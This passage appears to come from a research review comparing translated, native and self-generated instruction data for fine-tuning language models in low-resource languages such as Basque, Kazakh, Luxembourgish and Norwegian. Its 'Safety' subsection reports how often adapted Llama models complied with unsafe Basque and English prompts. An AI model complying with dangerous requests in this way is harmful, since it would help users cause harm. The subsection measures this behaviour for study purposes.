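They started from three models with 8 billion parameters: Meta's Llama 3.1 before any instruction training, the same model after further pretraining on Basque, and Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They trained these on different combinations of plain Basque text, English instructions and translated Basque instructions. After leaving out redundant combinations, they had 18 variants, including the unchanged Llama 3.1 Instruct.

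To make the English instructions, they gave Llama 3.1 Instruct only the opening of a conversation, so it wrote the user's message as well as the response. They removed duplicates, unfinished instructions, long repetitions and records the model itself rated as poor. They produced 4 million records but used only 1 million, because models trained on all of them tended to give worse responses.

The Llama model further pretrained on Basque then translated the records. The team filtered lightly, using simple rules to remove the translations that got stuck in repetition, about 1% of the total. In a small sample checked by hand, the translations were generally good but occasionally changed the meaning. For example, an instruction to translate a sentence into English became one to translate it into Basque.

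For 14 days, any Basque speaker could send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote on which response had better content and which had better Basque. About 1,680 people, most with high or native proficiency, gave 12,890 preferences. The researchers converted the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, setting the average model at 1,000.

The table shows the variants built from Llama 3.1 Instruct that are most relevant to translation. The benchmark column gives each variant's average accuracy on the same nine Basque tests.

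| Plain Basque text | Added instructions | Benchmarks | Content score | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | none | 50.78 | 766 | 783 |
| no | translated Basque | 51.03 | 924 | 943 |
| yes | none | 60.51 | 935 | 974 |
| yes | English | 62.27 | 1031 | 1036 |
| yes | translated Basque | 61.51 | 1045 | 1034 |
| yes | English and translated Basque | 62.36 | 1047 | 1038 |

With plain Basque text, adding translated instructions raised the language score from 974 to 1034, so flawed data were clearly better than none. English instructions raised it to 1036, and both together raised it to 1038. The differences among these three scores are well within the margin of error, and a gap of two to four points means voters would be almost evenly split. Translated responses did no visible damage to these models' Basque, but they added little to what English instructions provided, so a developer in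 this position could skip the translation and lose almost nothing.

The result also supports the idea that behaviour transfers between languages. It is compatible with the poor English-only results of Chen, Ji and colleagues if those were poor because their models got no plain text in the target language during fine-tuning. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the two studies' models also differ in age and amount of training.

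Translated data did look harmful when the starting model had not yet learned to follow instructions. Here are the language scores for those variants.

| Starting model | Plain Basque text added | English instructions | Translated Basque instructions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | yes | 1027 | 1002 | 1019 |
| Llama 3.1 with Basque pretraining | yes | 1026 | 994 | 1021 |
| Llama 3.1 with Basque pretraining | no | 1014 | 991 | 1008 |

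In all three rows, voters preferred the Basque of the models trained with only English instructions, and the 90% confidence intervals for the English-only and translated-only models do not overlap. In the second row, the content scores were almost the same (989 and 984), so worse answers probably do not explain the gap in language quality. A model that learns to respond from translated text alone may pick up more of that text's faults than one already trained to respond. Adding English instructions recovered most of the loss.

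The experiment also shows that fine-tuning on this scale is not purely superficial, because the translated instructions taught the model a good deal of Basque grammar, though no measurable local knowledge. The models trained four times on 503 million tokens of translated instructions. Without any plain Basque text, this training raised Llama 3.1 Instruct's accuracy on a Basque grammar test from 69.6% to 83.7%. Accuracy on questions about local Basque culture fell slightly, from 45.0% to 43.0%, whereas training on plain Basque text alone raised it to 66.3%.

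Sainz and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-parameter model on plain Basque text and English instructions, with no Basque instructions. Its language score of 1083 was level with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1082) and GPT-4o (1093), two leading models of 2024. They did not train a version of this size on translated instructions, so the result shows that translation was unnecessary but does not show that it would have done harm.

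Average scores on the Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the votes for content, language and overall preference. The correlation was especially high for tests first written in Basque. But the models varied widely in quality, and some had seen no plain Basque text, so the correlation is less useful for comparing similar models. For example, adding English instructions to plain Basque text raised the benchmark average by less than two points but the content score by 96.

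#### Safety

None of the models in the safety test had been trained on translated instructions. The researchers tested variants trained on plain Basque text and English instructions, along with the original Llama 3.1 Instruct models. They wrote 50 Basque prompts on subjects such as drugs and terrorism, some unsafe and some that only looked unsafe, and translated them into English. Three people judged the responses. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe response to an unsafe prompt.

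| Model | Basque | English |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, from Llama 3.1 Instruct | 24% | 16% |
| 8B, from Llama 3.1 without instruction training | 44% | 20% |
| 8B, original Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8% | 4% |
| 70B, from Llama 3.1 Instruct | 4% | 4% |
| 70B, original Llama 3.1 Instruct | 20% | 8% |

Starting from a model with safety training roughly halved the 8B model's unsafe responses in Basque. The original 8B model had an even lower rate in Basque, which Sainz and colleagues attribute to poor comprehension that led to incoherent but harmless responses. Poor comprehension does not explain why adaptation also raised the 8B model's rate in English from 4% to 16%. All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests there were only 25 unsafe prompts, so this increase would be three more unsafe responses.

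It is therefore still unknown whether translated instructions preserve or weaken refusals in Basque. This gap is serious for anyone who wants to use this data for alignment, because a model that writes good Basque can still comply with dangerous requests.

Basque is also a favourable case because it has billions of tokens of text and a language model that could translate the instructions fairly well. Developers have far less plain text to add for Livonian or Komi, so translated instructions might contribute more there, but the translations would also be worse.

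### Translated text for pretraining

Idahl and colleagues extend the case for translation to pretraining. The MultiSynt/MT dataset contains about 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, translated from 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text. They compared models trained on it with models trained on native web text in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. The models trained on translated text reached the native-text models' final benchmark score with 72% fewer training tokens, and scored about 15% higher after the same number.

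Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may come entirely from the quality of the English source, because they did not filter the native text as strictly. In Norwegian, models trained on native text were better at completing idioms and answering questions from the national broadcaster's quizzes. All these languages are well resourced, and the benefit for the smallest languages in the collection is untested.

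Translating pretraining text differs from translating instruction data. A model has to learn the language and the facts from pretraining text, whereas supporters of translated instructions say it does not need to learn them from fine-tuning. Pretraining text also has no instruction that must still match its response after translation, and no preference label that translation could make false.

The order of training matters too. In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Velasco and Roque (2025) pretrained small models on text translated from English into Indonesian and Tamil, then trained them further on native text. These models often did better than models trained only on native text, even when they saw less native text. Tasks that depend on culture, such as detecting toxic language, needed more of it. Instruction data usually come near the end of training, so there may be no later training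 on native text to correct what a model has picked up from translations.

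## The case for data written in the language itself

Supporters of native data argue that even a flawless translation keeps the English dataset's choice of questions, which reflects what English speakers know and need. Dolly, for example, includes a question about why NFL football is called football when players mainly use their hands. A filter can delete that record from a Kazakh translation, but the translation will contain a question about the *tündik*, the felt cover at the top of a Kazakh yurt, only if someone wrote one in English.

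Laiyk, Orel and colleagues (2025) write in *Instruction Tuning on Public Government and Cultural Data for Low-Resource Language* that when a user asks how to get a passport in a particular country, models tend to describe the procedure in countries where it is better documented.

### Asking speakers to write

The Aya Dataset, the human-written counterpart of the Aya Collection, is the largest attempt to have people write the data. Singh and colleagues built a website where volunteers could write a prompt with its response, edit an existing record, or vote a record up or down. Over about a year, 2,997 people in 119 countries registered. Their 204,114 records cover 65 languages, 31 of which the project classes as low-resource. Some records cover things an English dataset would probably leave out, such as the Igbo new yam festival and a form of Telugu poetry taught in schools.

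Volunteers wrote 138,844 of the records from scratch and made another 43,641 by editing each other's work. The remaining 21,629 are corrected records from older datasets, including 7,757 machine translations, so the dataset is mostly but not entirely native.

Coverage depended on who volunteered. Malagasy has 14,597 records, while Kurdish, with tens of millions of speakers, has 79. In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote all the records, and the Zulu and Sindhi data each come from a single volunteer. Burmese began with 35 volunteers, but they withdrew when civil war broke out. One contributor submitted 3,684 records in English, Somali and Arabic that were passages cut in two, with no request in them.

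About 81% of the volunteers' votes on the original Aya records were positive, compared with about 50% for xP3, and the translated datasets fell in between. This comparison is rough because the voters were also the contributors, and they tended to approve of longer records, which favours Aya's unusually long responses. The volunteers also judged only the records, so their votes don't show which data trains a better model.

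### Writing instructions for existing text

A cheaper method starts from the response. Speakers of hundreds of languages have already put text online, and a good deal of it would answer some question. In the method known as reverse instructions, a language model writes that question. Köksal, Thaler and colleagues (2024), in *MURI*, extended this to languages that the model cannot read, by translating in both directions. Their worked example is in Persian:

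1. Software picks a Persian passage about heterotopia, the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for places that are in some way "other".
2. The translation system MADLAD translates the passage into English.
3. Mixtral, an open language model, receives the English version and writes an instruction that it would answer: "Explain the concept of heterotopia as described by Michel Foucault."
4. MADLAD translates the instruction into Persian.

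The finished record pairs this translated instruction with the original Persian passage. Nobody trains on the English version.

Translation can therefore damage the data at two steps. An error in step 2 may lead Mixtral to write an instruction that the passage doesn't answer, and an error in step 4 may garble a good instruction. The worked example has a small mismatch of its own. The passage uses a Persian spelling of the foreign word "heterotopia", but the translated instruction uses *degarshahri*, coined from the Persian words for "other" and "city".

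The instructions are probably worst where data is scarcest. On chrF, which compares a translation's character sequences with those of a human translation, MADLAD's translations from English averaged 28.8 for the languages with the least data and 58.8 for languages one step below the best-resourced group. Still, SFT trains the model to write the untranslated passage rather than the awkward instruction.

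The method produced 1.7 million records in 194 languages. For the final version of the paper, published in 2025, Köksal and colleagues had native speakers of 13 languages rate 100 records each. On a scale from 0 to 1, correctness of language averaged 0.94 for the instructions and 0.83 for the responses. The responses were written by humans, but many came from web pages and still had headers, footers or other clutter attached. The match between instruction and response averaged 0.75.

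Most of the 13 languages are well resourced. Bavarian is the clearest exception, and 60% of the Bavarian "instructions" were not phrased as questions or requests. Bavarian has no standard spelling, and MADLAD mixed Standard German words into the Bavarian text.

Köksal and colleagues also compared their data with translated records from the Aya Collection. They chose ten languages for which Aya had no human-written data, including Welsh, Lao, Khmer, Kazakh and Slovak. They call all ten low-resource, though Singh and colleagues put half of them in a middle group. For each language, they took up to 15,000 records from each source and fine-tuned mT5, an older Google model that covers 101 languages. In one test, the models classified Bible verses by topic, where guessing scores 16.7%. In the other, they answered translated Dolly prompts, and Llama 3 judged whether each answer was better than the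 one a person had written in English.

| Training data | Correct classifications | Wins against the human answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 19.7% | not tested |
| translated Aya records | 35.1% | 3.4% |
| MURI records | 36.3% | 0.7% |
| both | 37.2% | 3.8% |

MURI did slightly better at classification, scoring higher in seven of the ten languages, but it trailed by 5.5 points in Kazakh. The translated data did better in open-ended writing, although every model did poorly. The writing test put MURI at a disadvantage because Google Translate translated the answers into English before Llama 3 judged them, which hid any advantage in natural phrasing. The Aya Collection also includes a translation of Dolly, so the models trained on translated data may have been trained on the test prompts.

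The result was similar at larger scale. A model trained on MURI's data for 101 languages scored 36.0% on translated MMLU questions, compared with 37.3% for Aya-101, which was trained largely on translated data. Aya-101 had about 25 million training samples, while MURI's whole dataset has 2.2 million. This suggests that mined text is an efficient source of training data, but the test only measures how well a model chooses answers to exam questions translated from English.

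### Luxembourgish responses to foreign instructions

Another way to avoid bad translations is to leave the instruction in a language that the model already writes well. *LUXINSTRUCT* (Philippy, Bernardy and colleagues, 2025) did this for Luxembourgish, which has about 400,000 speakers. The paper found that OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini could reliably understand Luxembourgish but not write it. The researchers therefore gave the model Luxembourgish Wikipedia articles and had it copy passages word for word and write an English instruction that each passage would answer. Software then discarded any passage that did not appear in the article.

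Other records come from a news site and a dictionary. The news site publishes in Luxembourgish, French and English, so an English article can serve as the prompt for a Luxembourgish headline. The full dataset has 391,551 records with English, French or German instructions and 145,793 with Luxembourgish ones. It is less varied than its size suggests, because more than half of the records are requests for either an example sentence for a dictionary word or a paraphrase of a news sentence.

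Philippy and colleagues argue that their data is better than machine-translated data and could produce better models. Their experiments don't test this, because the responses in the data were native Luxembourgish in every condition and only the language of the instructions changed. In the main experiment, they put four or eight example records into the prompt of Gemma 3, an open Google model, rather than training a model on them. They then asked it to respond to 50 new Luxembourgish instructions, and three LLM judges scored its answers.

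The larger Gemma model scored 67.1 out of 100 for fluency without examples. With eight examples, it scored 79.9 when the example instructions were in English and 76.4 when they were in Luxembourgish. Native responses therefore seem to help even when the instructions are in another language. However, the Luxembourgish instructions were machine translations, and their quality may explain the lower score. Two people largely agreed with the judges' preferences, but they saw only pairs on which all three judges had agreed.

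### Kazakh government and cultural texts

Kazakh has some 20 million speakers and plenty of text, including a cleaned corpus of 9 billion tokens described in *KazByte* (2026), but it is short of instruction data. Laiyk and colleagues set out to address this shortage with material about Kazakhstan. They collected 1,376 texts from the government's website and 4,400 pages on Kazakh culture from Wikipedia. GPT-4o extracted facts from each text and wrote an instruction and a response in Kazakh. Twelve native speakers with advanced degrees then checked and corrected all 10,600 records.

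Before correction, only 28% of the cultural records and 19% of the government ones were free of errors. GPT-4o's text had faulty grammar and awkward structure, and it sometimes used a Russian word even though the source text had the right Kazakh one. There were also errors of content. For example, one question about which document is required if a child is born abroad and one parent is a foreigner didn't mention that the document was for a passport application, so an annotator added this.

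Before choosing GPT-4o, Laiyk and colleagues had two native speakers rate 100 records from each of several models and 100 Kazakh records from MURI. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o's uncorrected records scored 4.04 for fluency and MURI's scored 3.41. The researchers attribute the gap to MURI's translation steps, but they wrongly assume that MURI also used OpenAI models. MURI used Mixtral and noisier source texts, which could also explain the gap. MURI's records scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on every measure.

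Laiyk and colleagues compared their own data with a translated and adapted Kazakh version of Alpaca. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 10 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3) on the Alpaca set, on their own data, and on both, then tested them with 700 multiple-choice questions written by Kazakh speakers. The table shows scores averaged across the three models.

| Subject | No fine-tuning | Translated Alpaca | Kazakh dataset | Both |
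|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditions | 45.0% | 46.4% | 48.3% | 50.1% |
| Constitution | 51.7% | 56.2% | 60.0% | 61.7% |
| Rights and society | 30.7% | 33.1% | 36.0% | 37.7% |

With 200 or 300 questions per subject, most of the individual differences are within the margin of error. But the order is the same for all three models on all three subjects, so the advantage is probably real. It is also expected, since the researchers chose tests that match their dataset's subjects. The result shows that models learn about Kazakhstan from records about Kazakhstan, which they mostly could not do from Alpaca's records. It does not show whether models also learn better Kazakh from native records. People compared the models' written answers, but only those of models trained on both datasets with those of the original models. *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, by Chen, Yu and colleagues,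 compares native and translated data under closer control.

In both the Kazakh and the MURI experiments, average scores were highest when developers combined native and translated data, which counts against treating the two as alternatives. Translated records bring a wide range of tasks and native records bring local content, though part of the gain may come from having more data.

### What native data costs

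Supporters of translation can accept the points about yurts and passports and still argue that most developers cannot afford data written in the language itself. *Aya Model* (2024) describes human-written instruction data as far more expensive to collect, and harder still to get in many languages. *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* used machine translation to create its Basque data for this reason. One of its two English sources had 9,500 handwritten records, which a team of Basque writers might conceivably match, but the other had 517,982 records generated by GPT-4.

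The Kazakh project shows roughly how much labour correction takes. Its 12 annotators each did the equivalent of five full working days, correcting about 177 records per person per day. At that pace, one person would need nearly 900 working days to correct 158,000 records, the size of Okapi's set for one language. Writing that many from scratch would presumably take longer. Machine translation of the same set costs tens of dollars in computing.

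Automation can lower the cost in languages that models now write well. *Saidzoda-CA-EmbeddingGemma-300M*, a November 2026 paper on a search model for Central Asian languages, describes using a Qwen model to write questions about existing Kazakh, Uzbek and Kyrgyz passages. A second model kept only the questions that the passage answered correctly, which left more than 250,000 in Kazakh alone. This method is similar to MURI but does not go through English. However, both models belong to the same family and may miss the same errors, and the Kazakh annotators' corrections show how much an automatic check could miss.

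The narrow range of these datasets is harder to fix. LuxInstruct has only seven types of task, and the Kazakh dataset covers government and culture but leaves out religion to avoid controversy. MURI's instructions lean towards requests for articles, biographies and histories, because that is what its sources contain. An encyclopedia has few examples of fixing a program, asking a user to clarify a request or declining to help with a dangerous one. All four collections contain instruction data, so developers who want native preference data still need people, or a model that writes the language well, to compare responses.

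Mined text may itself be translated. MURI's filters check for the wrong language, hate speech and duplicates, and a machine-translated web page could pass all of these checks. The model would then learn from translated responses that its developers believed to be human writing. Government pages in bilingual countries may also be translations, for example from Russian in Kazakhstan.

The smallest languages have little text to mine. MURI found fewer than 1,000 records in each of 33 languages. For Livonian, Purason and colleagues had only single sentences and nothing longer to use as responses. The few people who know Livonian could write dozens or hundreds of good records, but a larger dataset would have to come mostly from translation.

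## The case for translating prompts but not responses

Some researchers translate only the prompts and have a language model answer them directly in the target language. SFT trains a model to reproduce the responses in its data but not the prompts, so a clumsily translated prompt should do limited harm. This approach can use any collection of English prompts and needs no native writers.

### Letting a stronger model answer

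In an early example, *Bactrian-X* (Li, Koto and colleagues, 2023) used Google Translate to put 67,000 English prompts from Alpaca and Dolly into 51 languages, then had OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo answer each translated prompt. Together with the English originals, this made 3.4 million records. The researchers did not translate the responses because of the cost and because the results might contain translationese or answer in a way native speakers would not. Translating the prompts cost about $10,000. Generating the responses with gpt-3.5-turbo cost about $3,000, even though they are about three times as long.

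The quality of the data depends on how well the answering model writes each language. Native speakers of six languages graded a sample of responses from A to D for fluency and informativeness. In Arabic, Indonesian and Chinese, which are all well resourced, over 80% got an A or a B. In Tamil and Burmese, a significant share got a C or a D. Those responses date from April 2023, and current models write both languages better, but the problem remains for any language that no model writes well. A model can also produce translationese when it isn't translating, because most of its training data is English.

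Li and colleagues did not compare generated responses with translated ones. The Lamarr Institute's *Multilingual Instruction-Tuning* describes an experiment that comes close to that comparison. Its researchers translated LIMA's prompts and responses into German, French, Italian and Spanish, and drew an equally large sample from Bactrian-X, about 1,000 records per language. Models with 7 billion parameters did better on open-ended questions after training on the Bactrian-X sample than on the translated LIMA data. But the two datasets contain different prompts, and people wrote LIMA's responses while gpt-3.5-turbo wrote Bactrian-X's, so the advantage may have nothing to do with translation. GPT-4 scored the answers, and it may favour the style of its predecessor, gpt-3.5-turbo.

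### Training a Norwegian model on its own responses

Samuel and colleagues avoid the need for a stronger model that writes well. They have the model under training write the responses itself, in three stages:

1. **Pretraining in the language.** They began with NorMistral, an 11-billion-parameter model made by continuing the pretraining of the multilingual model Mistral Nemo for Norwegian. This stage is meant to supply all the fluency the model will need.
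2. **A short lesson in answering.** They fine-tuned it once on LIMA's 1,000 English examples, so that it would respond to requests in a chat format.
3. **On-policy training in Norwegian.** They translated the prompts of No Robots, a set of about 10,000 English records written by people. At each training step, the model wrote eight responses to each of 128 prompts, and an LLM judge scored every response from 1 to 10.

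The judge was the instruction-tuned version of Mistral Nemo. It received the human-written English response for comparison and wrote its assessment in English. Its instructions covered correctness, style, safety, reasoning and length, and capped the score at 2 for answering a Norwegian user in English. They mentioned readability but not whether the Norwegian sounded native.

Training does not use the scores directly. It converts each into an advantage, which measures how much better a response is than the others to the same prompt:

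$$\hat{A}(x,y^{(i)}) = \frac{r(x,y^{(i)}) - \mathrm{mean}\{r(x,y^{(1)}),\dots,r(x,y^{(G)})\}}{\mathrm{std}\{r(x,y^{(1)}),\dots,r(x,y^{(G)})\}}$$

Here r is the judge's score, G is the number of responses per prompt (eight), and std is their standard deviation. Suppose the judge gives scores of 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2, so the best response has an advantage of 1.5, the worst −1.5, and the two in the middle 0. For each prompt, training then minimises

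$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i |y^{(i)}|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat{A}(x,y^{(i)})\,\log\pi_\theta(y^{(i)}\mid x)$$

This makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. The formula resembles the SFT loss, except that SFT takes its responses from a dataset and gives them all the same positive weight. Another term penalises the model for becoming very different from the initial model.

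If the judge scored all eight responses two points lower, their advantages would stay the same, because anything that affects every score equally cancels out. A judge that writes poor Norwegian can therefore still be used to train the model to give more correct or concise answers, since the model is not given any of the judge's Norwegian to copy. However, a judge that preferred translated-sounding text could reinforce it whenever some of the eight responses contained it.

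#### What native speakers preferred

For comparison, Samuel and colleagues fine-tuned the same model, after the same English stage, on translated responses from No Robots. They also included Mistral Nemo, the model used as the judge. Each model answered 100 prompts written by Norwegians, which gave 300 pairs of responses. Five native speakers chose the more fluent response in each pair, meaning the one that was more natural, grammatical and easy to read, and ignored accuracy.

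The on-policy model had a win rate of 67.5% against the model trained on translated responses. A tie counts as half a win, and the annotators rated about a third of these 100 pairs as equal, so the on-policy model won about 51 outright and lost about 16. It also had a win rate of 91.8% against its own judge. The translated-data model had 87.5% against the same judge, which suggests that Norwegian pretraining matters more than the choice between the two fine-tuning methods.

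Most of the difference came from occasional traces of English. Asked to describe the Eurovision Song Contest, one version of the translated-data model began *Først arrangert i 1956, er Eurovision …* ("First held in 1956, Eurovision is …"), which is a common opening in English but close to ungrammatical in Norwegian. Another version wrote *på en natt i mai*, copying the "on" from "on a night in May", where Norwegian uses no preposition.

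The two models differ in training method and in who wrote the responses, so either or both could explain the result. Separating the two effects would require a third model, fine-tuned with ordinary SFT on NorMistral's own best responses.

#### Judges, translation systems and small doses

To test more variants, Samuel and colleagues trained a fluency scorer on pairs of Norwegian texts, either a language learner's sentence and its correction or a native sentence and a round-trip translation of it. When the annotators had a clear favourite, the scorer agreed with them 85.5% of the time, slightly more often than individual annotators agreed with the group. The on-policy model scored 92.2 out of 100, the translated-data model 85.7 and Mistral Nemo 65.3.

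They then repeated the on-policy training with eight different judges. Comprehension in the table is accuracy on questions about Norwegian texts.

| Judge | Judge's comprehension | Judge's fluency | Fluency of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.5 | 67.0 | 92.2 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 90.0 | 83.4 | 94.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.3 | 70.9 | 92.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 62.8 | 92.9 |
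| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 84.2 | 93.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 89.6 | 39.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 91.7 | 43.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.0 | 50.7 | 92.9 |

The judge's fluency and the trained model's are almost uncorrelated (0.067). Eight judges are too few for a precise estimate, but the ranges are convincing on their own, since the judges' fluency varies by 45 points and the trained models' by about 2.

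Fluency also held up over a long training run, rising from 87.5 to about 93 in the first 50 steps and then staying there. The early rise came from the model no longer answering in English, as it sometimes had after the English examples, rather than from any improvement in its Norwegian. Fluency fell during training in the model trained on translated responses. Kunz's experiments with translated Swedish are consistent with this.

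Even a small amount of translated text seemed to reduce fluency. When the 1,000 examples in the second stage were in English, final fluency was 94.2. When they were machine-translated into Norwegian, it was 91.0, even after the on-policy training that followed. Training on the English examples four times instead of once also lowered fluency, to 92.8. Samuel and colleagues conclude that developers should avoid translated responses entirely. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a drop of 3.2 points, since changing the judge alone can move the score by 2.

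Translation quality made a much larger difference. Here are the fluency scores of models fine-tuned on No Robots as translated by five systems.

| Translation system | Parameters | Fluency of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Tower+ | 72.7 billion | 85.7 |
| MADLAD | 10.7 billion | 82.4 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 75.5 |
| Seed-X | 7.5 billion | 73.4 |
| OPUS-MT | 0.1 billion | 68.2 |

The best and worst translation systems are 17.5 points apart, while Tower+ is only 6.5 points behind on-policy training. A developer who has to train on translated responses can therefore gain a lot by choosing a better system. The comparison includes no frontier language model and predates TranslateGemma, and either might further narrow the gap with on-policy training.

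### Choosing pairs from 64 responses

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) combined translated prompts with DPO and tested the result on more languages. It used TranslateGemma to translate 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish, all well-resourced languages. The models were EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model, both already able to follow instructions. Each model wrote 64 responses to every prompt, and a reward model trained on English preferences scored them.

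The method, CroCo, then picks two of the 64 responses:

$$y_w = \arg\max_{y} R(x,y), \qquad y_l = \arg\min_{y}\,\big|R(x,y) - (\mu_x - 2\sigma_x)\big|$$

R is the reward model's score, and μ_x and σ_x are the mean and standard deviation of the 64 scores. The chosen response y_w has the highest score, and the rejected response y_l has the score closest to two standard deviations below the mean. If the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 4, CroCo rejects the response whose score is nearest to 2. If the scores follow a bell curve, only one or two of the 64 would fall below that point, so the rejected response is poor but often not the worst. Earlier work on English found that such pairs train a model better than pairs that use the lowest-scoring response.

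The researchers argue that a reward model trained on English preferences is good enough because DPO depends only on which response in a pair is better. The reward model can score all Danish responses too low as long as it ranks them correctly. CroCo's models generated all their responses before training began, whereas the Norwegian model kept generating new ones during training.

The table shows how EuroLLM-9B's average benchmark score changed under five kinds of training. "Own best" means SFT on the highest-scoring of the 64 responses to each translated prompt. In the "DPO, English" column, the prompts and the model's responses are both in English.

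| Language | Before | SFT, English data | SFT, translated data | SFT, own best | DPO, English | DPO, translated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 65.0 | −1.2 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| German | 47.4 | +0.7 | +0.4 | −2.0 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Spanish | 51.8 | −1.0 | −2.9 | −1.7 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| French | 52.2 | −2.7 | −2.0 | −1.3 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Italian | 54.3 | −4.7 | −7.6 | +1.2 | −0.7 | +3.6 |
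| Dutch | 68.0 | −1.6 | −3.9 | −1.7 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Average | 56.5 | −1.8 | −3.6 | −0.9 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

SFT on translated data lowered the model's score by 3.6 points on average, while DPO on the model's own responses raised it by 0.9. But SFT on the original English data also lowered the score in five of the six languages, by about half as much on average, so translation cannot explain all of the drop. Fine-tuning a finished model on responses it did not generate seems to overwrite some of what it had learned, whatever language the responses are in.

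Results from languages outside the training data support this. SFT on translated data in the six languages and the English originals lowered EuroLLM-9B's Norwegian score by 5.7 points, although the data included no Norwegian translations. DPO on the model's own responses raised the score by 0.5 points. The settings may also have favoured DPO, because SFT used a learning rate 40 times as high and so changed the model much more at each step.

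The "own best" column provides the comparison missing from the Norwegian study, since it keeps SFT and changes only the source of the responses. Training EuroLLM-9B on its own best responses instead of translations cut its average loss from 3.6 points to 0.9. The smaller Aya model did not benefit, and its losses depended on the training method rather than the source of the responses. In the same six languages, it lost 5.3 points after SFT on translations and 6.1 after SFT on its own best responses, while DPO left its scores almost unchanged.

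Zhang and colleagues also applied DPO to EuroLLM-9B using responses written by the Aya model. The average gain over English and the six other languages was 0.2 points, compared with 0.4 when they used EuroLLM's own responses. They take this to confirm that a model should learn from its own responses. However, the difference is tiny. The Aya model is also weaker, so its responses were probably worse as well as different from EuroLLM's own.

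These results also give only weak support for translating the prompts. DPO with translated prompts beat DPO in English in four of the six languages, but the average advantage comes from Italian, which has only three tests. Without Italian, English is slightly ahead (+0.6 against +0.3). This fits the Basque experiment of Sainz and colleagues, in which English instructions and plain Basque text did as well as translated instructions. Most of CroCo's benchmarks test knowledge and comprehension, though, so they are a poor measure of how well a model writes.

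Two LLM judges evaluated the open-ended writing. After a correction for their preference for long responses, the CroCo version of EuroLLM-9B beat the original in all seven languages, with win rates of 54% to 58% from the first judge and 51% to 57% from the second. The judges disagreed about the Aya model, whose win rates were 56% to 66% with the first judge but below 50% in Danish and English with the second. No native speakers took part, so CroCo's effect on fluency is still unknown.

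Zhang and colleagues separately trained EuroLLM-9B on Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, which have far less text. The LLM judge preferred the CroCo version to the original model in all four, and CroCo did better against the original than either kind of SFT did. This result is the most relevant to smaller languages but has the weakest support. The paper reports the reward model's accuracy for several large languages but not for these four, and a judge that is weak in Maltese, for example, may miss errors in it.

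### Using an English model's own preferences

The reward can also come from the model itself. As the derivation of DPO implies, a model trained with DPO contains a hidden reward: how much more probable a response has become since before that training. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, use this to carry preferences from English into other languages. A Llama 3 model that has had DPO in English writes ten responses to a translated prompt, and each response y gets the score

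$$R_c(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\mathrm{en}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x_{\mathrm{en}})} - \alpha|y|$$

The prompt x_en is the English original, preceded by a request to answer in the target language. The last term penalises length. The researchers pair the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for further DPO, then repeat the process with the improved model.

Scoring against the English prompt was more accurate than the alternatives. In Spanish, Russian, German and French, these scores agreed with GPT-4o on 61% to 69% of pairs, compared with 54% to 57% when the model received the translated prompt. When the model translated the responses into English before scoring them, agreement fell to 46% to 48%, no better than chance. This is a reason to be wary of Okapi's rankings, which also relied on English translations, although Okapi used ChatGPT, which translates better than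 an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

After two rounds, the average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo in English and those four languages rose from 13.7% to 26.4%, or from 12.3% to 18.2% after correcting for length. In a separate run on languages with less data, the uncorrected win rate rose from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai and from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali. Swahili started with the lowest score and gained the least, rising from 3.4% to 6.3%.

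In CroCo's comparison, a separate, finished 8-billion-parameter model trained with the method scores 3.6 to 10.0 points below EuroLLM-9B in English, German, Spanish and French. Zhang and colleagues describe this as degrading the baseline, but they did not apply the method to EuroLLM-9B, so the gap may only mean that EuroLLM-9B was the better model from the start. In tests by Yang and colleagues, knowledge and reasoning scores stayed level throughout training.

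### What the approach requires

On-policy training can preserve a model's fluency, but Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot suddenly teach a model to write fluently, at least without a reward for fluency. Norwegian and most of the languages in CroCo have enough text to pretrain a fluent model, but Livonian does not. A Livonian model trained this way would learn to prefer the least bad of eight bad responses.

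Tibetan is an intermediate case. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own Tibetan output, but they first had to fine-tune it on 5,000 examples so that it would reliably produce usable text in the right script. They then rewarded outputs for being close in meaning to a reference text and for not mixing languages. The method therefore needed Tibetan data at both stages, and the tasks were translation and headline writing, which are much narrower than conversation.

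The judge must also understand the language. All eight judges in the Norwegian study answered at least 86% of the comprehension questions correctly, so the study did not test how a judge that understands the language poorly would perform. This condition is probably easier to meet than the first, since Alastruey and colleagues found that models can often understand small languages that they cannot write. For many of these languages, a developer could find a competent judge even if there is no fluent model to train.

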